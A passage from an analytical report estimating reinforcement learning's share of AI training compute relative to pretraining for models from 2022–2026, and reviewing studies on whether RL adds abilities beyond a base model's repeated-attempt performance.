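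DeepSeek gave similar detail for R1, its first well-known reasoning model, when *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025. R1-Zero, an experimental version trained with RL alone, took about 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75% of the 2.66 million that DeepSeek had spent pretraining the base model, V3. R1 took about another 46,000. Post-training for both models together took about 5.5% as many chip-hours as pretraining.

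In May 2025, Epoch AI cited a much higher outside estimate, Ege Erdil's calculation that R1's RL involved about 2 trillion tokens and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 20% of V3's pretraining. DeepSeek's later figures rule this out, because doing that much arithmetic in 146,000 chip-hours would require each chip to average 1.1 × 10^15 FLOP per second, which is above its peak speed for 16-bit numbers and more than half its peak for 8-bit numbers. At a more realistic utilisation of 5–10%, R1's post-training would have taken 3–5 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1–2% of pretraining.

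Two other reasoning models from 2025 had even lower ratios of RL to pretraining compute. Nvidia used 140,000 chip-hours on RL for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which Epoch AI puts at under 1% of the original model's pretraining. Meta had paid for that pretraining, so RL was a much larger part of what Nvidia itself spent. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, Epoch AI estimated 460 million tokens of RL (90 steps × 64 problems × 8 attempts × roughly 10,000 tokens per attempt), or less than 0.01% of pretraining in FLOP.

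Both developers had first fine-tuned their models on reasoning written by stronger ones, Nvidia with output from R1 and Microsoft with output from OpenAI's o3-mini. Much of the skill therefore came from RL that other companies had paid for, which a ratio based only on the final model's own RL leaves out. A low ratio doesn't show that the same skill would be cheap to produce without a stronger model to copy.

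### Two charts from OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI has disclosed how much its RL compute grew but not how much it used. When it announced o3, it showed a chart of scores on the AIME mathematics competition against training compute, with o3 at ten times the compute of its predecessor, o1. The presenters didn't explain what the compute axis measured. Epoch AI argues that it almost certainly shows RL compute alone, because an early version of o1 scored around 25% with about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, and a model with so little total training compute would probably have failed the test.

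A tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3 isn't enough to work out how o3's RL compared with its pretraining. If both models used the same amount of pretraining compute, o3's RL took 10% of that amount if o1's took 1%, and 55% if o1's took 5.5%, which was R1's ratio in chip-hours. The only other clue from a leading American developer at the time was a January 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which Epoch AI quotes. Amodei wrote that spending on RL was still small "for all players" and that companies were working to raise it to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

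xAI made the first prominent claim of parity. In xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the company announced that it had used its cluster of 200,000 chips to run RL "at pretraining scale". A chart at the launch showed RL for Grok 4 as about equal to its pretraining, and pretraining as no larger than Grok 3's. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports that xAI put Grok 4's RL compute at ten times Grok 3's.

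According to R&D World, Elon Musk said at the launch that xAI had increased training tenfold from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and tenfold again to Grok 4. If the chart is right, the second increase can only describe RL, because total compute would have risen by only about 80%, from 1.1 times the compute used for pretraining to 2 times. xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba said the cluster had allowed ten times more RL compute than any rival model had, but rivals hadn't published the figures needed to check this.

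The time available gives a rough check on the unit. Grok 4 came out 142 days after Grok 3, and 200,000 chips can supply 682 million chip-hours in that time. If Grok 3's pretraining took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a plausible amount for a cluster of about 100,000 chips, it used 238 million chip-hours at 35% utilisation and a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second per chip. xAI could have matched that amount of computation in about a third of the available time.

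Matching pretraining in FLOP would have been much harder, because the whole cluster would have had to run RL at 12% utilisation for all 142 days. Xiaomi's run reached only 1.3–4.3%, although its long agent sessions were probably harder to run efficiently than Grok 4's tasks. Parity is therefore believable in chip-hours but doubtful in FLOP. xAI also said it had made its training six times more compute-efficient. If the chart counted that gain as extra compute, RL used less hardware than the chart suggests.

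### DeepSeek-V3.2 and the open models

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a post-training budget "exceeding 10% of the pre-training cost". This is a developer's written statement about its own model, but it gives only a minimum and leaves three of the five questions partly open.

It is unclear how much of post-training the 10% covers, because the work had two stages. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists in six domains, including mathematics, programming and search, each with large-scale RL. It then used their answers to train one general model and gave that model thousands more steps of RL. If the 10% covers only the second stage, post-training's full share is higher.

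The denominator of the 10% figure is also ambiguous. DeepSeek made V3.2 by training a checkpoint of the previous version, V3.1-Terminus, on another 946 billion tokens, mainly to adapt it to a form of attention that needs less compute. That is about 6% of the 14.8 trillion tokens used to pretrain the original V3. If "pre-training" meant only this extra stage, 10% of it would be about 0.6% of V3's pretraining. DeepSeek almost certainly meant the original run, since it presents the budget as unusually large for an open model. Counting the 946 billion tokens as post-training would raise the ratio from 10% to roughly 16%.

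DeepSeek doesn't say what the percentage in that sentence measures. If it is a share of V3's 2.66 million chip-hours, the budget was at least 266,000 chip-hours. This is about 1.8 times what R1 and R1-Zero took together and would cost about $530,000 at $2 an hour.

Olmo 3's published schedule allows a firmer calculation. Pretraining took about 40,700 chip-days, and the 21-day extension of RL took 4,704, or 12% of the pretraining figure. This leaves out the first five days of RL, so the full ratio is slightly higher.

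### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor has reported the highest ratios. It builds its Composer models by further training a base model, and has released several versions quickly.

Cursor built Composer 1.5 on the same pretrained model as Composer 1 but used 20 times as much RL, according to Plushcap's *Introducing Composer 1.5*. Digital Applied reports that post-training used more compute than the base model's pretraining. If nearly all of that post-training was RL, Composer 1's RL must have used at least about 5% as much compute as pretraining, which is close to R1's ratio in chip-hours.

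By the formulas in the previous section, RL matches pretraining in FLOP when the model trains on three-quarters as many tokens as it did in pretraining. For a base model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, that is about 11 trillion tokens of rollouts, or 117 times as many as in Xiaomi's run. If RL runs at a seventh of pretraining's utilisation, it would need only about 1.6 trillion tokens to match pretraining in chip-hours. That is still a large number, but it makes the claim much easier to believe for chip-hours than for FLOP.

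#### What the 85% includes

Cursor built Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5. According to a caption in Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, 85% of the newer model's compute went to "additional training and RL". The 85% combines the two, so it is not the share of RL alone.

The additional training includes continued pretraining, which this report counts separately as mid-training. Cursor describes the optimiser it used for that stage of Composer 2.5, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* confirms that the company reused its Composer 2 recipe. In that recipe, described in the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor first trained Kimi K2.5 on a large amount of text, mostly code, in passages of 32,000 tokens. It then lengthened the passages to 256,000 tokens, fine-tuned the model briefly on selected coding tasks, and began RL.

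The most natural reading is that the remaining 15% is the pretraining of Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot paid for. When Composer 2 came out, Moonshot confirmed in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that its model was the foundation and that Cursor used it under a commercial agreement. On this reading, the 85% is everything Cursor added. The next table shows what that 85% would mean for RL under different splits.

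| RL's part of what Cursor added | RL as a share of the total | RL relative to all pretraining and mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 21% | 0.3 times |
| 50% | 43% | 0.7 times |
| 75% | 64% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 85% | 5.7 times |

RL exceeds the rest only if it took at least 59% of Cursor's own compute. That is possible, but the 85% doesn't establish it.

Even if the split were known, one could not attribute the improvement to RL alone, because RL's results depend partly on the training before it. Cursor tested this on a smaller model from Alibaba's Qwen family. It gave three copies different amounts of continued pretraining, then put each through the same fine-tuning and the same number of RL steps. The copies that predicted code better after fine-tuning also scored higher in RL.

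Composer 2 had a similar ratio. Doolpa's *xAI to Supply Tens of Thousands of GPUs to Cursor* (2026) attributes about three-quarters of the model's total compute to Cursor's continued pretraining and RL. Both models have the same base, so if Cursor calculated the two percentages in the same way, its compute rose from 3 times Moonshot's pretraining compute to 5.7 times, an increase of about 90%.

#### Why the 85% is probably not a share of FLOP

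Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active weights. Moonshot trained its predecessor, K2, on about 15 trillion tokens and then continued with about 15 trillion more for K2.5:

6 × 32 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP

If this is 15% of the total, Cursor added 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. That would be about 170 trillion tokens of continued pretraining, nearly six times as many as Moonshot used, or about 128 trillion tokens of RL, which is a billion rollouts of the length Xiaomi reported. Cursor never trained on the same task twice for Composer 2. On that basis, a billion rollouts at 16 attempts per task would need about 60 million different tasks. If the base figure covered just K2.5's own 15 trillion tokens, all these numbers would only halve.

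The same percentage is unremarkable if it measures chip-hours. At 35% utilisation on chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, pretraining Kimi K2.5 would take 4.6 million chip-hours. Cursor's 85% would then be about 26 million, which 20,000 chips could supply in 54 days for $52 million at $2 an hour. Doolpa reports that Cursor arranged to rent tens of thousands of chips from xAI to train Composer 2.5. The 85% therefore probably measures chip time or money, or else includes experiments, so an analyst shouldn't apply it to a FLOP count.

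Cursor also trains Composer on real users' sessions and releases improved versions several times a day. A customer's session is then also a rollout, so its compute could count as either serving or training. It is unclear from the caption which way Cursor counts it.

#### The successor with its own base

When Cursor announced Composer 2.5, it also said that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), using ten times as much total compute. In June 2026, Huxiu's *Cursor发布1.5T参数新模型并推出Origin平台，SpaceX以600亿美元股票完成收购* (2026) reported that the model had more than 1.5 trillion weights and that the two companies had pretrained it on over 100,000 chips, without Kimi. By then, SpaceX had agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion in stock. Constantin's *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* (2026) reported that the companies planned to release their first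 joint model in early July.

That model appears to be Grok 4.5, the first that SpaceXAI built with Cursor's help (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). Cursor says the model's training included trillions of tokens of Cursor's own data, much of it from developers working with agents, as well as RL on difficult problems in software and other knowledge work.

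A ratio for Grok 4.5 would be easier to interpret than Composer's because the same group paid for both pretraining and RL. It could also be much lower. If the companies had repeated Composer 2.5's RL within a total budget ten times larger, RL's share would have fallen from at most 85% to at most 8.5%. They probably increased the amount of RL, but a high share for Composer 2.5 doesn't imply a high share for its successor.

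Huxiu also mentions speculation that Cursor and Grok would each run their own RL on one shared base. Splitting the pretraining cost between the two finished models would double each one's ratio of RL to pretraining cost, but a thief who stole only one of them would still get the benefit of the whole pretraining run.

### The reported ratios side by side

Percentages in the table are relative to pretraining unless marked otherwise.

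| Model and date | Ratio | Unit | Who paid for pretraining | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Fine-tuning and RL: 1.8% | FLOP | OpenAI | Published compute for each stage |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 2025 | RL: 3.75% | Chip-hours | DeepSeek | Published chip-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | Post-training, including R1-Zero: 5.5% | Chip-hours | DeepSeek | Published chip-hours |
| o3, 2025 | RL: 10 times o1's, no ratio to pretraining | Not stated | OpenAI | A chart with an unexplained axis |
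| Llama-Nemotron Ultra, 2025 | RL: under 1% | FLOP | Meta | Published chip-hours and an assumed utilisation |
| Phi-4-reasoning, 2025 | RL: under 0.01% | FLOP | Microsoft | Published steps and an estimated answer length |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | RL: about 100% | Not stated | xAI | A chart and the phrase "at pretraining scale" |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | Post-training: over 10% | Not stated | DeepSeek | One sentence in the technical paper |
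| Olmo 3, 2025 | Extended RL run: 12% | Chip-hours | Allen Institute | Published chips and days |
| Composer 1.5, 2026 | Post-training: over 100% | Not stated | Not stated | A second-hand summary |
| Composer 2, March 2026 | Continued pretraining and RL: about 75% of the total | Not stated | Moonshot | A second-hand report |
| Composer 2.5, 2026 | Continued pretraining and RL: 85% of the total | Not stated | Moonshot | A caption on Cursor's website |
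| MiMo-V2.6-Pro, September 2026 | RL: 0.43% in FLOP, 6–22% in dollars | Both | Xiaomi | Published tokens and RL cost, with assumed pretraining prices |

The ratios for InstructGPT, the two R1 models and Olmo 3 are established. Those for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, Phi-4-reasoning and MiMo depend on assumptions, but no reasonable change to those assumptions would bring RL to parity with pretraining in FLOP. DeepSeek's 10% is credible as a minimum, though its exact meaning is uncertain. Every ratio near or above parity is based on a chart, a caption or a second-hand account.

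This pattern arises partly because open developers, which tend to have fewer chips, release more detail, while the companies that can afford the largest RL runs disclose the least. The low figures in the table are therefore poor estimates for a closed frontier model. Parity between RL and pretraining in chip-hours is plausible for such a model in 2026, and an analyst could reasonably use it as a high case. The high case in FLOP should be several times lower unless there is evidence of unusually efficient RL.

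### Epoch AI's forecast of convergence

In May 2025, Epoch AI predicted that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would reach the frontier of total training compute "perhaps within a year", and that its growth would then slow to the frontier's rate of about fourfold a year.

Epoch AI took R1's 6 × 10^23 FLOP of RL compute as a rough starting point and put the largest training runs at over 10^26. If the frontier was at 10^26 and growing fourfold a year, RL compute growing tenfold every four months would catch up in about 11 months. At tenfold every three or five months, it would take 8 or 15. Starting from a lower estimate of 3–5 × 10^22 FLOP, based on R1's chip-hours, lengthens the 11 months to 16–18, which puts the date at roughly September to November 2026. Even with that correction, the forecast had RL catching up by now.

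American developers' statements fit the early part of this path. OpenAI's tenfold increase from o1 to o3 took about four months, and xAI's from Grok 3 to Grok 4 took about five. If xAI's chart measured FLOP, xAI reached parity two months after Epoch AI made the forecast.

DeepSeek's post-training compute grew far more slowly than tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would have grown about 560-fold in the eleven months between R1 and V3.2, to some 82 million chip-hours, or 31 times V3's pretraining. The company reported only that post-training had passed 10% of pretraining, which implies an increase of at least 1.8-fold. The true increase may have been larger, but a company that had used 31 times as much compute for post-training as for pretraining would not describe it as over 10%.

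Composer 2.5 doesn't confirm the forecast either, despite its high ratio. Epoch AI compared RL with the largest training runs in the industry, while Cursor compared its own work with the pretraining of one fairly cheap base model. Even at full utilisation, 26 million chip-hours would yield about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, less than frontier training runs used in May 2025.

Cost makes it unlikely that RL has fully caught up with pretraining in FLOP. At fourfold annual growth, a frontier of 10^26 FLOP in May 2025 would have reached about 8 × 10^26 by November 2026. An RL run of that size at 5% utilisation would take 4.4 billion chip-hours on chips with the same peak speed as before, or $8.9 billion at $2 an hour. Anthropic had roughly $6.5 billion of compute spending left after serving customers in the first half of 2026. Newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar, and at 20% utilisation the run would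 cost $2.2 billion, so a very efficient developer might manage it. Matching the frontier in chip-hours would cost only about $1.3 billion, which several companies could afford.

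## Judging whether the share will keep rising

In June 2025, SemiAnalysis still described spending on RL as small compared with spending on pretraining. At that level, a developer could increase its RL spending tenfold without much effect on its budget. That stops being true as the cost of RL approaches that of pretraining, so further growth depends on how much RL improves a model compared with other uses of the money.

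### Growing from a small base

If RL costs r times as much as pretraining, increasing RL spending tenfold while pretraining spending stays fixed multiplies their combined cost by (1 + 10r) ÷ (1 + r). The table sets the cost of pretraining at 100.

| RL | Total | RL's share | Effect on the total of ten times more RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 1% | Rises 9%, to 110 |
| 10 | 110 | 9% | Rises 82%, to 200 |
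| 100 | 200 | 50% | Multiplies by 5.5, to 1,100 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 91% | Multiplies by 9.2, to 10,100 |

If the budget for one model grew fourfold a year, which is You's figure for Anthropic's compute spending, it would cover the 9% increase in about three weeks and the 5.5-fold increase in about 15 months. At OpenAI's threefold growth, covering the 5.5-fold increase would take 19 months.

As RL grows, it stops being a small share of training sooner in dollars than in FLOP. Ten times more RL for MiMo-V2.6-Pro would have added about 4% to its training FLOP but 51–162% to its training bill, given the earlier range of cost ratios.

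### The ceiling on a single RL run

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports the most careful public measurements of how much models improve with more RL. The experiments used more than 400,000 chip-hours, and most of them trained a model with 8 billion weights on maths problems. Every 100 training steps, the researchers measured how often the model solved 1,000 problems held back from training, with 16 attempts at each. They compared training methods in short runs, combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, and ran it for 100,000 chip-hours.

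They fitted each run with an S-shaped curve:

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R is the success rate after C chip-hours, and R₀ is the rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the success rate approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

For the standard ScaleRL run, the ceiling A was 0.61, B was 1.92 and C_mid was 2,542 chip-hours. Twice C_mid brings 79% of the possible gain, four times brings 93%, and ten times brings 99%. The longest run used larger batches and had a higher ceiling of 0.645. According to its fitted curve, the first 50,000 chip-hours brought 93% of the possible gain, and the next 50,000 brought only about another 5% of it. Khatri and colleagues had predicted the second half of that run from the first, and the results closely matched their prediction.

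Training methods differ in how fast they learn and in their ceiling, the best performance they can reach, so a method that leads early can fall behind later. In one comparison, calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Once all the good choices were combined, undoing any one of them mostly slowed learning and barely changed the ceiling.

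These ceilings apply to a fixed model and a fixed set of tasks. The study used extra compute for more passes over the same problems, whereas a commercial developer can buy new problems. A larger model also had a higher ceiling, 0.71, and overtook the small one using a sixth of the RL compute. This gives developers a reason to spend on pretraining even when they want to improve RL.

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) fits a different curve to models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. On this curve, each doubling of compute cuts the failure rate by the same percentage, which implies no ceiling below 100% success. The two results are compatible if Tan and colleagues measured the steep middle of Khatri and colleagues' S-shaped curve. When Khatri and colleagues fitted the type of curve Tan used to their own longest run, it predicted a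 ceiling of 100%, although the run was levelling off near 65%.

### Ord's case that RL scales badly

A developer can also get better answers by letting a finished model think for longer. Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) uses OpenAI's published charts to compare this with doing more RL. Letting o1 think for 100 times longer raised its score on the AIME mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is about half as steep on a logarithmic scale, so climbing from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 (100 × 100) times more RL.

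OpenAI's later chart for o3 fits this rule, with scores rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL. With ten times o1's RL, o3 also needed about a third as many tokens to match o1's performance. Ord found the same threefold reduction in tokens between o3 and GPT-5 on two other tests and took it as a sign of another tenfold increase in RL. OpenAI hasn't said how much RL GPT-5 had, so that comparison can't confirm the rule. Kourabi and Patel do at least report that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from the same base model, GPT-4o.

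Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that RL gives a model very little information to learn from. Each token provides about 3 bits of information late in pretraining, whereas an RL task scored pass or fail provides at most one bit per attempt, however long the attempt is. RL therefore provides about 30,000 times less information per token than pretraining when an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, and nearly 400,000 times less at the 130,000 tokens typical of Xiaomi's run.

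Ord notes that these are upper limits on learning, that partial scores can carry more than one bit, and that much of the information in web text is worthless. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the model developer Zyphra, makes a similar point, which 张 reports in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*. Fine-tuning on examples trains a model to match every token, including many that don't matter, while RL's single bit concerns only whether the answer was right. Counting bits therefore probably exaggerates RL's disadvantage.

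Ord estimated that RL had already grown about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply that cost by about a million. He expected one or two more tenfold increases before "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that longer thinking is often the cheaper way to improve results on tasks a model can already do, but objects that the 10,000-fold figure comes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. Ord found a version of the o1 chart with relative numbers, which partly answers the objection, but the training curves still cover only one company's models on one kind of test.

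Another point in the reply is that better methods can make the RL line steeper. ScaleRL's line was more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, an older method, though at far lower compute than OpenAI used. If the line in Ord's comparison became twice as steep, RL compute would need to grow only 100-fold to match the gain from 100 times more thinking. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL while it was a small part of the total cost, so later methods have probably improved on o1's.

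Its other argument is that the price of a given capability falls by a factor of about 5–10 each year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of the problems on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million and cost about a third as much, despite its higher price per token. This mainly addresses Ord's concern that long thinking will stay expensive for users. It also applies to training, because a model generates a rollout the same way it generates an answer to a customer. Cheaper tokens let a developer do more RL for the same money, but they don't raise the ceiling.

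### How a developer would split its budget

Ord's figures imply a best split between pretraining and RL. Suppose that each tenfold increase in pretraining adds a points of capability and each tenfold increase in RL adds b points. The gain from one more dollar is then proportional to a ÷ P for pretraining and b ÷ R for RL, where P and R are the amounts already spent. A developer gets the most from its budget when the two are equal:

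RL's share = R ÷ (P + R) = b ÷ (a + b)

Ord's rough guess is that a millionfold increase in RL gives the same gain as a 100-fold increase in pretraining. If so, RL needs six tenfold increases to match two in pretraining, which makes b a third of a and the best share for RL 25%. If better methods doubled b, the best share would be 40%.

Newer data support the upper end of that range. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 4 December 2026) gives Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts text. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) lists several models' losses beside their scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss but scored only 137.

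GPT-4.5 had roughly ten times as much pretraining as GPT-4. If GPT-4o had about as much as GPT-4, the tenfold increase in pretraining from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 added 10 points. The tenfold increase in RL from o1 to o3 added 6.5 points. On that assumption, the formula gives a share of 39%. This check is crude because Anthropic's scores come from tests run with different settings, and o3 may also have thought for longer than o1.

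The 25–40% figure is a share of spending. If RL runs at a seventh of pretraining's utilisation, 25% of the spending pays for only about 5% of the FLOP.

Savings on serving customers could justify a higher share. If a developer raises RL spending from $100 million to $1 billion, and the model then needs a third as many tokens for the same results, as o3 did compared with o1, the serving bill falls by two-thirds. The extra $900 million pays for itself if serving the model would otherwise cost more than $1.35 billion. The earlier rough estimate of Anthropic's serving costs was $2.4 billion for half a year, across all its models.

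SemiAnalysis's estimate of 55% for Anthropic and OpenAI together is far above 40%. In the chart Lambert showed, pretraining also falls from 67% of their compute to 7%, so the 55% is about eight times pretraining's share. But company totals may include many RL experiments and several rounds of RL on one base model, so the ratio for any single model could be much lower.

### What is pushing the share up

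Longer tasks are the clearest upward pressure on the share in 2026. Lambert cites a chart from Microsoft AI covering a million rollouts from one day of a production run. The median rollout took 2 minutes for instruction following and 93 minutes for software engineering, with 249 exchanges between the model and its tools. Many newer tasks also need a language model to grade them.

Monitoring is a newer cost. OpenAI estimates that checking its models' reasoning adds about 20% to the compute being monitored. Rollouts made up 44% of Xiaomi's RL bill, so monitoring all of them at that rate would have added about 9% to the bill.

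Developers are buying more environments too. 许 reports in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈* that SemiAnalysis expects developers' data budgets to exceed $10 billion in 2026. That is several times the total vendor revenue calculated earlier, so the figure probably includes in-house work or is too high.

More expensive rollouts and tasks raise RL's share of spending only if developers keep doing as much RL as before. Under the formula above, they would do less RL and spend the same share on it.

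Regulation could also favour RL. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that companies agree on common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's warning that limiting pretraining alone could lead developers to do more RL.

The largest budgets still have room for more training compute. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). backslashN notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that this total includes RL, though a commenter there points out that "most" may leave out the largest models.

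This lowers the earlier estimate of $8.9 billion for RL that matches pretraining in FLOP, because that estimate assumed a much larger frontier run. If a model used 10^26 FLOP, half of it for RL, the RL would cost about $560 million at 5% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. Anthropic could afford that, but ten times as much RL would cost $5.6 billion, nearly all the money it had left after serving customers in the first half of 2026.

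### What is pushing it down

Pretraining is improving again. Kourabi and Patel wrote in January that OpenAI had fixed the problems that had held back its pretraining. Radar Digital cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen 4–10 times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. 机器之心 reports a sharp drop in loss for a model that Anthropic trained in November and hasn't released. These reports don't show that the cost of pretraining has risen, because better data and methods can lower loss without more spending.

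Developers have also found cheaper ways to pass what one model learned in RL on to another. Millidge said that mid-training on synthetic reasoning now takes a model about 80% of the way to the final RL checkpoint. Much of that reasoning presumably comes from models that have already been through RL, so the developer pays for the expensive RL attempts once and uses the results in later models. The developer then spends more on mid-training and less on RL. Merging specialists by distillation saves less on the first model, because the developer still has to train every specialist.

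A shortage of good tasks could also hold RL back. Reusing tasks eases the shortage, up to a point. Tan and colleagues found no significant harm from repeating a set of maths problems up to 25 times, though 100 repetitions led to overfitting. But their maths training barely improved coding or science, and larger models got worse at logic puzzles. If that holds at the frontier, a developer needs separate tasks for every field it cares about. Millidge is more optimistic, and told Dwarkesh Patel in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that RL already produces some generalisation in practice.

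### A share that rises and falls

Millidge also said that a base model eventually stops improving under further training, which is why developers pretrain a new one. Post-training's share of a model's cost is therefore likely to rise with each version built on the same base and drop when developers switch to a new one.

Suppose a base model costs $100 million to pretrain and its first release adds $33 million of RL, which is 25% of the total cost. If total RL spending triples with each of the next two versions, RL's share rises to 50% and then 75%. If the developer then pretrains a new base model for $400 million and spends the same $300 million on RL, the share falls to 43%.

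A reasonable estimate is that RL will make up a quarter to a half of the dollar cost of training a 2027 model built on a new base. For later versions built on the same base, the share could be well above that range. An analyst therefore needs to know how old a model's base is before applying an industry-wide trend to it.

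## Measuring what post-training adds to a base model

The RL share measures a developer's spending, not how much worse off a thief would be with only the base model. RL may give a model new abilities, or make it more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. A thief can't use an ability the base model lacks, but can often make up for poor reliability by running the model many times and keeping an answer that works.

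### One attempt or a hundred

Researchers separate these effects with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In practice they generate n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random selection of k would include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A model's pass@k on a test is the average of its pass@k on each problem.

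Take an invented test with 100 problems of three kinds.

| | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 60 easier problems, success per attempt | 16% | 90% |
| 20 harder problems, success per attempt | 2% | 30% |
| 20 impossible problems, success per attempt | 0% | 0% |
| **pass@1** | **10%** | **60%** |
| **pass@100** | **77%** | **80%** |

RL made the model six times as likely to succeed on a single attempt, but pass@100 rose by only three points. The base model would match the RL model's single-attempt success rate if it had 14 attempts at each easier problem and 18 at each harder one. Repeated attempts only help if the user can recognise a correct answer. A test suite can check code, but there is no similar check for legal advice.

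In long tasks, a gain in reliability can look like a new ability. Suppose a job has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes 1.2% of jobs, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 82%. The weaker model would need about 147 attempts at the whole job to have an 82% chance of finishing it at least once.

### Base models that catch up

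*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started the current dispute. For maths, the researchers compared base versions of Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion weights) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) with RL-trained versions of the same models. They also tested programming and visual reasoning, where the starting models had already had some fine-tuning. They sampled up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

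The RL models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL version at 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

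Yue and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-weight model with RL themselves, and tested it during the run on 821 competition problems held back from training.

| Stage | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps of RL | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Pass@256 probably fell because RL favours approaches that already earn rewards, so the model uses fewer others. Making the RL model's output as random as the base model's narrowed the gap only slightly.

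*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a similar result for a smaller Qwen model. After RL, the model solved 29 school-level maths problems that the base model had got wrong when it always chose the most probable token. The base model solved each of the 29 at least once in 64 randomly sampled attempts. Much of what short RL runs taught was how to present answers in the required format. In one experiment, though, 2,000 further steps also raised accuracy from 30% to 41% under marking that ignored format.

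### Objections about guessing

A model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning, and this becomes more likely with more attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On school-level problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 it had answered correctly, and the RL model for 23 of 25. The AIME samples were tiny, with valid solutions to 5 of 6 problems for the base model and 4 of 6 for the RL model. Programming problems provide better evidence, because a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a guess, and the base models caught up with the RL models there too.

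Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts a correct answer only if a language model acting as judge also approves the reasoning. They applied it to the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 and an RL version of it. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the RL model scored higher than the base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. It showed no improvement on Minerva, perhaps because its RL training covered only maths problems with whole-number answers.

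The measure's reliability depends on the judge. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested three judges, including the one that Wen and colleagues used, on 720 correct solutions. They also changed one number in the middle of each solution so that the surrounding steps no longer supported it. Wen and colleagues' judge accepted 90% of the unaltered solutions and 92% of the altered ones. It evidently rejected many of the base model's solutions in the earlier study, but probably not by checking each step. In newer models, CoT-Pass@k also differs from ordinary pass@k by an average of only 4.1 points, compared with 19.7 for the older generation.

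### Longer runs and more attempts per task

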